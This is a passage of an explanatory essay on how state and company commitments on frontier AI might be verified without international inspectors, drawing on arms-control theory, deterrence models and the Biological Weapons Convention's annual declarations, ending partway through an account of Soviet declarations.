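# Verifying AI commitments without international inspectors: national declarations, peer review and reputation

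## What verification means when no inspector comes

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. A commitment is a public promise by a state or company to do something or refrain from it, whether or not the promise is legally binding. For decades governments have checked one another's promises about weapons, pollution, reactor safety and money laundering, sometimes with international inspectors but often without them. Governments and companies have now promised restraint and safety measures on artificial intelligence (AI), but no international inspectorate exists to check these promises. Others have to rely on public statements, review by other governments, outside evidence and the consequences of being caught in a lie.

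Many of these promises concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers fit a model to data in a training run, which for the largest models occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The processing power needed to train or run a model is called compute, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the strongest systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, though such figures date quickly. Compute matters for verification because training above a given FLOP threshold requires buildings, chips and electricity, and five of the ten detection methods the paper describes need little or no access from the suspected state. Satellites can reveal far less about whether a developer has kept a promise to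 test a model carefully before release.

### Promise, declaration, check, response

Discussions of international agreements often conflate commitment, declaration, verification and response. A state first makes a commitment. It then issues a declaration, its own statement of what it has, does or has done, so that others can judge whether it keeps the commitment. Others verify whether it does, and if they find a breach, they respond or let it pass.

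Any of these can exist without the rest, so a promise's legal force is a poor guide to whether anyone can check it. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975 not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, yet the word "verification" does not occur in its text. According to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), each party has had to judge the others' compliance with its own resources. By contrast, the Stockholm Document of 1986 provided for inspections on demand, although it was a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary or politically binding steps, such as exchanges of data, that states take to reduce suspicion. Guzman (2003) treats an agreement's legal form, its procedure for settling disputes and its monitoring as separate tools, each of which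 gives states more to lose from a violation.

Diplomats often reserve the word "verification" for a full system with inspectors. In 1968 a British minister told a disarmament conference that verification, in the sense negotiators normally used the term, was not possible for biological weapons. UNIDIR's handbook *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) defines it more broadly, as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. Under this definition, satellite photographs and sceptical readings of annual reports can both be part of verification.

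States have to judge compliance themselves, with or without inspectors. A panel of government experts concluded in *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008) that international bodies may have a mandate to verify, but that states bear the final responsibility for deciding whether a party complies. Without an inspectorate, governments have one less source of evidence for that decision.

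Verification without supranational inspection loses a rich source of information. Supranational inspection means access to sites, records or systems by inspectors from an international body that a state has agreed to admit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. Both employ permanent staffs of international civil servants. States declare their facilities, and inspectors check the declarations on site. Some visits follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, others come at short notice, and a challenge inspection follows an accusation by another state. According to UNIDIR's handbook, the host may shroud equipment unrelated to the treaty, switch off certain computers and object beforehand to individual inspectors, so "anytime, anywhere" access hardly ever happens.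 Even so, someone the state does not employ visits the building and compares it with the paperwork. The IAEA does this in every non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the large majority that nobody suspects, because any of them with the technology could misuse it.

### From declaration to response

Without inspectors, verification happens at a distance, in a series of steps that can each fail. A state issues a declaration, and others compare it with earlier declarations and independent evidence. They ask the state about any discrepancies, and after it answers, they adjust how much they trust it or how they act.

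A useful declaration lets outsiders calculate what later reports should show. UNIDIR's handbook gives the example of a treaty under which a state declares 35,000 troops as its starting figure and must cut them by 10 per cent a year for five years. The next report should therefore show 31,500. The simplest failure is that no report arrives, and it is hard for outsiders to tell why. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to adopt laws and controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but some willing states turned out to lack the capacity to carry out their obligations. The expert report from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs nonetheless warns states that staying out, or taking part reluctantly, may arouse suspicion.

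A false report does more damage than a missing one, especially if it is the first. Suppose the state in the example had 45,000 troops. It could declare 35,000 and then report five reductions, each consistent with the last, while keeping 10,000 undeclared soldiers throughout. Some treaties provide for inspections to confirm the starting figures. Without that confirmation, comparing the declarations only with one another will never expose the lie.

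Verification therefore needs independent evidence, meaning information on compliance that the declaring party does not control, such as satellite images, trade data and air samples. Part of it comes from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and seismic sensors. The term is also used as a euphemism for intelligence of every kind. Private groups collect evidence as well. Landmine Monitor, a consortium of campaigning organisations, gathers and publishes information every year on how states act in relation to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, including states that have not joined it. A state can also make itself easier to watch. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons obliged the United States and Russia to open the roofs of their missile silos on request, for a set time, so that the other side could count what was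 inside by satellite.

Comparison depends on skilled people to interpret the enormous volumes of data that satellites and sensors produce. The handbook reports that in 2003 even the United States, the best-equipped country, struggled to use everything it collected in good time. Software has since taken over some of the sorting, but it can't help when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one. The UN experts concede that for some weapons, and for equipment with both civilian and military uses, outsiders may be unable to detect a violation or to confirm that what they detected was illicit.

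Governments may then question one another, either privately through diplomats or openly in a meeting of the parties. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of "biological aggression" after an insect pest ravaged potato crops in one Cuban province, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal consultation. Both governments and many others were satisfied with how the consultation went, although it left the accusation undecided. A state can also stonewall, or give an answer that nobody can test. And a government with good evidence may prefer not to ask, since a precise question would show the other side how much its satellites can detect.

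The last stage is the response to a breach. If the breach was a mistake, the UN experts recommend advice and practical help. If it was deliberate, the options range from demands for clarification to action by the Security Council. Other governments can also drop their own restraint or refuse the next deal. The offender may also suffer reputational damage, losing trust, future agreements or standing because others saw it break its word. Theorists dispute how much this matters to governments. This stage fails when a breach has no consequences. UNIDIR's handbook argues that even weak verification deters cheating, because a cheat can never be certain of escaping notice. But this assumes that detection would harm the cheat, and the handbook admits that verification can do little against a party that does not mind being caught.

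### How far outsiders get in

Peer review adds questions and recommendations from other governments to this long-distance procedure, without turning it into inspection. Those governments assess another government's conduct, usually from its own report. *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill, 2013) compared five such systems, covering African governance, development aid, money laundering, nuclear regulation and the safety of European reactors. Reviewers generally begin with a questionnaire or a file of documents, which they measure against an agreed standard. They clear up ambiguities with the government concerned and write a report. Publication and follow-up increase the pressure to act on it.

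Some peer reviews include visits, in which reviewers interview staff and see how things work in practice. But the reviewers come as invited colleagues, on the host's terms. Under the scheme Revill sketches for biological weapons, a government would volunteer for review and choose which facilities the visitors saw. He states explicitly that peer reviews are not inspections or audits. The IAEA does both, sending inspectors to account for nuclear material and arranging peer reviews in which experts from other countries assess a host's nuclear regulator.

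| Arrangement | Who looks | Who decides what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments that receive it, and the public if it appears openly | The declaring state |
| Peer review on paper | Experts from other governments | The reviewed state, though reviewers can ask for more |
| Peer review with a visit | Invited colleagues from other governments | The host, in agreement with the visitors |
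| Routine inspection | Inspectors under a treaty, often from an international body | The treaty, within limits that protect unrelated secrets |
| Challenge inspection | The same, after an accusation | The accusing state, often subject to a vote of the treaty's members |

The table runs from least to most intrusive. Satellites and other national technical means don't fit this order, because they need no consent but can't see inside buildings.

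The measures in the middle rows appeal to governments for the same reason that they are weak evidence. Revill lists the fact that peer review is not verification as both an advantage and a disadvantage for the biological weapons treaty. It is an advantage because it makes peer review easier to accept for states that had quarrelled over verification for a decade. A host that chooses the sites can show real improvements in its laws and laboratories, but it can also leave the one laboratory that matters off the programme.

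### Why states choose promises that do not bind

These arrangements rest largely on soft law, meaning written international norms without binding legal force, such as political declarations, codes of conduct and guidelines. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use the term more broadly. They call law hard when it is precise, binding and interpreted by a third party such as a court, and softer when any of these features is weaker, so a vague treaty also counts as soft. Their explanation of soft law's appeal applies under either definition. Soft arrangements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, let states with different interests compromise, and suit subjects on which nobody yet knows how a rule will turn out.

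Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, puts more weight on domestic politics. An informal deal is quick and avoids ratification, which in the United States takes two thirds of the Senate. Among the formal treaties he cites for contrast, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven and then failed to win ratification. Governments can also change or abandon an informal deal more easily, and they can keep it secret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington let Moscow know that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey, but kept this out of the public settlement to avoid being seen making a concession.

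Lipson argues that an informal promise is less believable than a treaty because it is less visible and more equivocal, whereas a treaty openly stakes a state's reputation. Among the conveniences of informal promises, secrecy harms verification most, because third parties cannot check a promise they have never heard of. Speed and flexibility do less harm, since a political declaration that a government drafts in a month may be as precise, and as easy to monitor from outside, as a treaty that takes eight years.

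We can therefore learn more about an uninspected promise by asking what outsiders could see and what consequences a breach had than by looking at its legal form. In March 1981, for example, the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the unratified SALT II agreement if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Each side monitored the other's weapons itself. Washington came to believe that the SS-X-25, a missile in Soviet flight tests, was a new type that the agreement prohibited, and President Reagan reported this and other alleged violations to Congress. Moscow denied the charges and made its own. The two governments had a joint commission for such disputes, but they could use it only to consult. So outsiders could see a good deal, including missile tests, and still disagree about what it meant.

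In December 1986, the United States exceeded the SALT limits by putting into service a bomber with cruise missiles, and defended the step as a sanction for Soviet violations. The Soviet Union thus lost the benefit of American restraint. It is unclear how far this was a penalty, since the agreement would have expired by then anyway and Reagan had campaigned against it before he took office.

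## Why a state might keep a promise that nobody inspects

Some states keep a promise because they never wanted to do what it forbids, so how closely others watch them hardly matters. The harder case is a state that would gain from cheating. Its choice depends on how much it would gain, how likely others are to find out, and how they would respond.

### When exposure deters

Call the gain from cheating G. Let p be the chance that others expose the breach and trace it to the right state, and L the loss that follows if they do, for instance through sanctions, a rival's rearmament or the end of a profitable deal. In the simplest model, the prospect of exposure deters the state when

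p × L > G

If a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if exposed, the probability of exposure, p, must exceed 0.25 to deter it, since a quarter of 40 is 10. If it gains 100, no value of p is enough, because even certain exposure would lose it only 40. Better satellites can raise p, but the loss from exposure, L, depends mostly on how other governments choose to respond.

In this model, a state that cheats keeps its gain even after exposure. That is realistic for a secret weapons test, whose results nobody can take back, but not for a secret factory that the state has to close once others find it. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the average gain from cheating falls to (1 − p) × G, and the promise holds when p exceeds G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, the threshold is then about 0.71, which is high but no longer impossible. So it matters how early others discover a breach,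 as well as whether they do.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a fuller model, in which one state may secretly arm over many short periods while the other watches with its own intelligence services. In each period the secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of it. If it does not succeed, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. The breach therefore comes to light in each period with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If the programme has a one-in-ten chance of success and an even chance of detection, that is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The cheating state then loses the concessions that the other was making in return for restraint. Those concessions are limited, because the other state will not offer more than the deal is worth to it.

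In a "closed deal", the monitored state admits no inspectors and gives no other help with monitoring. Coe and Vaynman conclude that two rivals can reach such a deal only if outside monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. The temptation depends partly on the limit the deal sets. A state with nuclear expertise that has promised to own no warheads needs closer watching than one that has promised to own no more than a hundred, because a few hidden warheads change the balance of power far more when the limit is zero.

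### What a bare declaration adds

Suppose 100 states have promised not to run a certain weapons programme. Eighty are honest and 20 are cheating, but all 100 declare that they have no such programme. An outsider who gave each state an 80% chance of being honest before reading its declaration should still give it 80% afterwards, because the honest and dishonest states filed the same statement.

Now add independent evidence that would expose a cheat half the time and never implicates an honest state. It exposes 10 of the 20 cheats. Of the 90 states with a clean record, 80 are honest, so trust in each of them rises to about 89%. If the evidence would expose a cheat 90% of the time, only two cheats remain among 82 clean states, and trust rises to about 98%. The general rule for this example is

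trust = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × the chance that a cheat escapes notice)

Finding no violation is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one had it existed. American intelligence agencies applied this logic to Iraq in 2002. They had little direct evidence of forbidden weapons programmes, but did not take this as a sign of innocence because Iraq had successfully hidden such programmes in the past. But Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

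Although this calculation depends only on the evidence, a declaration still matters because it fixes a claim that later evidence can contradict. If a state has published a list of its facilities and called it complete, a satellite photograph of an unexplained building shows that the state lied. If the state has never listed its facilities, the same building is only a curiosity.

Breaking a promise also tends to draw a harsher response than doing the same thing without having promised anything. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) illustrates this with the 1972 treaty that restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, it argues, a new Soviet defence system would have led Washington to build its own or make some other limited countermove. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have set off hostility "across the board" and endangered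 cooperation for a long time. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning carries over to declarations. Suppose a secret activity is worth 10 to a state, and exposure would set the state back 20 if it had declared nothing and 40 if it had lied in a declaration. Deterring the state would then take a 50% chance of exposure if it had declared nothing, but only 25% if it had lied.

When states have something to lose by lying, a declaration can also be informative by itself. If the fear of exposure persuades half of the 20 cheats to say nothing, 90 states declare "none" and 80 of them are honest. A state that declares "none" is then 89% likely to be honest, even before anyone checks satellite images. This works only if honest states declare, and some fail to report because they lack the staff.

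### Why most promises seem to hold

Governments appear to keep most of their international promises, though nobody can prove it. Chayes and Chayes ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give three reasons for it. First, officials have little time to reconsider every rule, so once a treaty is in force, ministries follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes an open violation must work hard to persuade others. Second, governments spend years negotiating treaties and often discover their own interests as they do, so the final text usually suits them reasonably well. Third, officials generally accept that they ought to obey the law, as most people do.

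Chayes and Chayes treat deliberate cheating as the exception and attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and to social or economic changes outside their control. They recommend settling disputes about meaning, sending money and technical help, and making each state's conduct more visible to the others. They expect visibility to deter deliberate cheats even without sanctions, because likely discovery lowers the expected benefit of cheating. But with no penalty, a cheat can still expect to gain (1 − p) × G, where p is the chance of discovery and G is the gain from cheating undiscovered. The risk of discovery alone therefore deters cheating only when this expected gain is smaller than the cost of the secret programme.

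Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member finds that the orchestras in her district rehearse far less than those in another district but play no more wrong notes at concerts, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that orchestras with little rehearsal time choose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. A fair test of whether punishment is needed has to consider what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

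In one model, two countries both start with tariffs of 100%. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each country gains by secretly keeping its tariffs up, and this gain grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. For a cut of 5%, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to make both countries comply. Even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of no more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the model also yields a general rule that the offender must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, whatever the harm to the victim.

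The historical evidence is mixed. SALT II fits the argument well, since it allowed both superpowers to increase their land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40%. World trade also fits, because governments made retaliation against offenders almost automatic when they agreed to lower barriers further. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, fits less well because it demanded a lot but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues play down the arms treaties of that period because the Soviet system was nearing its end, but the Soviet Union lasted another four years after the INF Treaty. Informal penalties may partly explain why the treaty doesn't fit. Dai, in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment helped some agreements between the United States and the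 Soviet Union to hold, even though the texts provided for none.

Violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 are harder for Chayes and Chayes to explain, because neither vague wording nor a shortage of money accounts for building a ship too large. The treaty capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but the United States built two of nearly 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both p and L were low. According to the political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics hampered its response to those it knew about.

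In the deterrence condition, both camps attribute high compliance to a small G. Chayes and Chayes think G is small because negotiators fit the promise to the parties' interests, while Downs and colleagues think it is small because states avoid burdensome promises. For an easy promise, the disagreement matters little in practice, and reports and technical help may be enough. For a burdensome promise, Downs and colleagues are more convincing, because help does not change the preferences of a government that can comply but would rather not. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention whaling states that kept strictly to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless we know what the state would have done without the promise.

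### How far a bad reputation travels

Other states can penalise a state that breaks its promise. In the political scientist Thompson's summary of Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), states fear reciprocity, in which others stop cooperating in turn, and retaliation, in which others punish them. They also care about their reputation, because they need to look trustworthy to find future partners. Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law, but still expects them to comply often.

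Reciprocity and retaliation work best between two rivals, each of which can hurt the other by abandoning its own restraint. They are weaker among many parties because punishing one offender can also hurt those that complied. For example, a government that starts polluting again in response to one violation harms every neighbour that kept its word. A post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), notes that Guzman himself regards both tools as weak when many states are involved. Its author doubts that reputation makes up for this weakness in treaties like the one that established the court.

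A reputation for compliance is valuable because it makes a state's next promise believable. Guzman made this point in an abstract that the International Law Reporter (2008) reproduced, and said that no theory yet explained in detail how states gain or lose such a reputation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations, so other governments may still trust it about weapons after it has broken a promise on trade. This can greatly reduce L, the penalty for a breach. If all of a state's future deals are worth 40, but only 8 of that comes from deals on the subject of the breach, then L falls from 40 to 8, and breaking the promise for a gain of 10 is worthwhile even if exposure is certain.

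The legal scholar Rachel Brewster also divides a state's reputation by government. Foreign partners may blame a broken promise on the leaders who broke it and give their successors a fresh start. A leader near the end of a term then has little to lose, since most of the damage to reputation would come after the next election. But according to the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty after a change of leaders can make arms control between adversaries possible.

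These arguments contradict Chayes and Chayes's claim that a serious breach would bring hostility in every area of relations. American–Soviet relations in the 1980s support the narrower view. Despite their dispute over SALT II, the two governments concluded the INF Treaty in 1987. That treaty provided for intrusive inspections, so neither side had to rely on the other's reputation. One case cannot settle the matter, particularly since the Soviet Union denied violating SALT II.

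Governments may also choose not to accuse another state of a violation they could prove. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, contends that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a state considering cheating expects others to ignore proven violations half the time, an L of 40 is effectively only 20, and the chance of exposure needed to offset a gain of 10 doubles to 50%. Chayes and Chayes would call some of this restraint sensible, because retaliation over a minor breach can start a long feud. But a state that wants its rivals to expect punishment can't overlook every breach to preserve good relations.

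### When openness is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman explain that an honest state with a doubtful reputation often refuses to let others inspect it because access that would reveal cheating may also reveal where the state is weak. The watching state could use that knowledge to attack it or out-arm it. A deal with open monitoring has to allow enough access to expose a breach, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In their model, the two sides could always reach a deal if openness carried no such danger, however tempting it was to cheat.

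Refusing inspectors access is poor evidence of guilt when an innocent government would also have good reason to refuse. Iraq before the 2003 war is a stark example. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites tied to his security, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

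Democracies have also feared what inspections would expose. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because visitors would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany. Archival records of such cases are good evidence that leaders feared exposure, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have made deals. Coe and Vaynman believe the Iraq war would have been avoidable without this dilemma, although Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

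Doing without inspectors reduces the risk of exposing secrets but does not remove it. Coe and Vaynman include voluntary reports among the sources of this risk, because a careful reader may infer more than the government meant to disclose. Good design can limit what verification reveals. American negotiators of the INF Treaty first demanded access to almost any Soviet missile facility, then realised that they could not accept the same terms at home. They settled on narrower inspections and a sensor at a factory exit, which could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

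Where no such compromise is available, states can only limit what they can see from outside. Coe and Vaynman present the interwar naval treaties as a success of this kind, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. But Downs and colleagues list ships that exceeded the treaties' size limits. The two accounts are compatible if the treaties limited the number of ships, which outsiders could count, more effectively than their exact tonnage, which outsiders could not measure. The British Admiralty knew that small excesses would escape notice and expected to discover any large one.

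### When civilian and military uses look alike

Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but the military and civilian uses of many technologies are harder to distinguish. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how this has affected arms control. It classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When the uses are hard to tell apart, other states need a closer look to detect cheating, and if the technology is in wide use, that closer look exposes many unrelated secrets.

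| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits that each superpower could monitor itself |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Production of nuclear material | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships | Limits monitored by intelligence services |
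| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they improved, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Moscow wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington replied that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would expose too much about American space systems.

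Technologies of this kind also produce false alarms. In the example of the 100 states, suppose independent evidence still exposes half of the 20 cheats, but one in ten honest states has innocent activities that look like a breach. The evidence now implicates 10 cheats and 8 honest states, so an accuser would be wrong almost half the time. Governments that know this will hesitate to accuse anyone, and an exposed cheat can plausibly claim to be one of the eight. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state may be punished even when it complies.

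The two studies, which share an author, differ on why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, with the same boosters. A decade later its missiles stood in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The better satellites and the changes in the missiles both raised p, but we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

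Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. Only five technologies fall into the dead zone, too few to rule out other reasons for failure, and a treaty covers one of them, biotechnology, though it has no working verification system. States can evidently make promises in the dead zone, but they have trouble finding out whether others keep them. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up there too, because the signs of its purpose are hidden in code. This forecast applies more to weapons software than to the large, power-hungry sites where developers train frontier models.

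For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use a capability instead of banning them from having it. Outsiders can see that a satellite has rammed another one even if they can't tell what else it is able to do. A promise about use is easier to check and exposes fewer secrets, but other states can respond only after the damage has happened.

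## Biological weapons: annual declarations and invited peer visits

Biotechnology is the only field in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone that has a treaty. A vessel that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and researchers need dangerous germs to develop treatments against them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore allows a state to hold germs and toxins only for peaceful purposes, and only in types and amounts that fit those purposes. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of reports on the convention's meetings, notes that this rule covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet. Because the rule depends on purpose, an outsider who learns of a stock of anthrax still has to work out why the state keeps it.

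The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When it was negotiated, Britain doubted that full verification was possible, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. In the 1990s the parties began to negotiate a legally binding protocol with compulsory declarations and visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. That left the parties with the annual declaration forms they had introduced in the 1980s.

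### What states report each year

At a review conference in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They described the exchange as politically binding. Experts drew up the first forms in 1987, and the next review conference, in 1991, extended them.

| Form | What the state reports | Subject added in |
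|---|---|---|
| Zero | Cover page, with boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | 1987 |
| A, part 2 | Programmes of defence against biological weapons | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Scientific publications | 1987 |
| D | Promotion of contacts between scientists (dropped in 2011) | 1987 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
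| F | Past offensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

Outsiders can check Forms B and C far more easily than some of the others, because online services report outbreaks long before an annual return could and public databases now list most scientific papers. For the same reason, a careful reader learns little new from these two forms. Form A matters more because it covers some of the places where a state could hide weapons work, but it leaves out many others. Several experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that scientists can do much of the riskiest research outside the highest-containment laboratories, at sites that the returns may miss. A full list of these lower-containment laboratories would be very long in a country with a large research sector.

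The declaration forms have barely changed since 1991, but work that once required large-scale production of a germ now fits into a much smaller space. A laboratory's floor area and staff numbers are therefore weaker evidence of what it could do.

A return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. Every party may read every return, but the public can read only those that the filing state chooses to release. The convention's secretariat, a small office in Geneva called the Implementation Support Unit, distributes the returns and publishes statistics on who filed. It has neither the mandate nor the staff to assess their contents, so other governments have to spot omissions, such as a laboratory that appears in the publications of a state's own scientists but not in its return.

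Few governments have time to read one another's returns. States may file in any of the six official languages of the United Nations, and the secretariat does not translate what they file. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half the convention's annual budget. Since March 2024 the online portal has offered automatic translation, but only for public returns, because the translation relies on outside software. Governments must still translate confidential returns themselves, and these may well be the ones that interest them most.

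### How many states take part

Before 2021, no more than half of the parties filed a return in any year. The number of returns has since grown, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 for 2023 and 113 for 2024. The convention now has 189 parties, so about four in ten did not file in 2024. Another 101 returns had arrived by 11 August 2025, so that year could set a record. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026) page gives the running count for 2026.

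Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023 instead of 106. They left out four duplicates, such as the English and French versions of Canada's return, but adding these back would give 108, so duplicates alone cannot explain the difference. Late filing probably can, because states may file at any time after the deadline, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* page. The count for 2023 also seems to have risen gradually. In December 2023 the head of the unit put participation at 54%, or roughly 100 returns. Nobody has confirmed that late filing explains the gap, which is too small to affect the trend.

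Only 31 of that year's 104 returns were public, so independent researchers could read returns from about one party in six. This matters more than it would under a treaty with inspectors, because outside researchers could do some of the analysis that the secretariat has no mandate to do.

The growth in numbers looks fairly durable, because states that file once tend to continue. Of the 128 parties that filed a first return in 2020 or earlier, 88 (69%) filed in at least half of the following years. Excluding those that had filed steadily since the scheme's first five years, the proportion is 60%.

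### What diplomats and experts make of the returns

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of the interviewees, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers sorted the responses under 73 thematic codes and counted how often each came up. They focused on themes that appeared in at least ten interviews or that one of the two groups raised much more often than the other, and added some topics they had judged important in advance.

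The method is good at mapping opinions but cannot show how accurate the returns are. The researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly and only two were with states that had filed rarely or never. The study's explanations for why governments fail to file therefore come largely from governments that file regularly.

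Interviewees disagreed on whether filing the annual declarations is compulsory. Some said that a political commitment is still a commitment, and that the parties adopted the declarations by consensus, just as they adopt their budget contributions. Others considered anything short of a legal duty voluntary. This disagreement gives a government that does not file a respectable excuse, and other governments have little reason to treat its failure to file as a sign of guilt.

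The other obstacle is the work involved. Officials preparing a first return have to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work, and in a small foreign ministry the same few people also write reports for several other bodies. Later returns are easier because officials can update the previous one. Because it considers some data better than none, Japan has proposed that newcomers start with a single form and add others over the years.

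Many delegations said that compiling the return had taught them about their own country's laboratories and exposed gaps in their laws. Other governments gain much less from the return. Interviewees widely worried that some states leave things out on purpose, and they thought a state unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything that others could not already learn elsewhere. Governments also leave things out by mistake, for instance when they understand "biodefence" differently. Because there is no procedure for asking about an omission, readers can't tell whether it was deliberate.

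The convention obliges parties to consult one another about problems, but only a few delegations reported following up on returns with other governments. Several interviewees wanted a routine way to ask questions about returns, less formal than the treaty's consultations, but feared that states might stop filing if it felt like an audit. Some also doubted the reasons for keeping returns confidential. States routinely give other international bodies similar or more sensitive information, and a few may not know that their returns are confidential, having chosen the setting years ago and never reviewed it.

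Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. They describe a vicious circle in which governments make little use of the returns, so filing seems pointless and fewer states file, which leaves even less to use. The number of returns has risen since 2021, which suggests that governments can break this circle, at least when it comes to filing. It is unclear whether more people are reading the returns.

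### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text. Yet it ran a vast biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after the convention opened for signature. Part of the work took place at institutes of Biopreparat, which the government founded in the 1970s and presented as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines.

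From 1987 the Soviet Union also filed annual declarations, in which it described its laboratories as places of permitted research and declared no offensive programme. This was easier because the forms then covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, but not past or present weapons programmes.

Other governments had reason to suspect the Soviet Union long before it submitted its first annual declaration. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak. The dispute was still unresolved when the parties agreed to the declarations in 1986.

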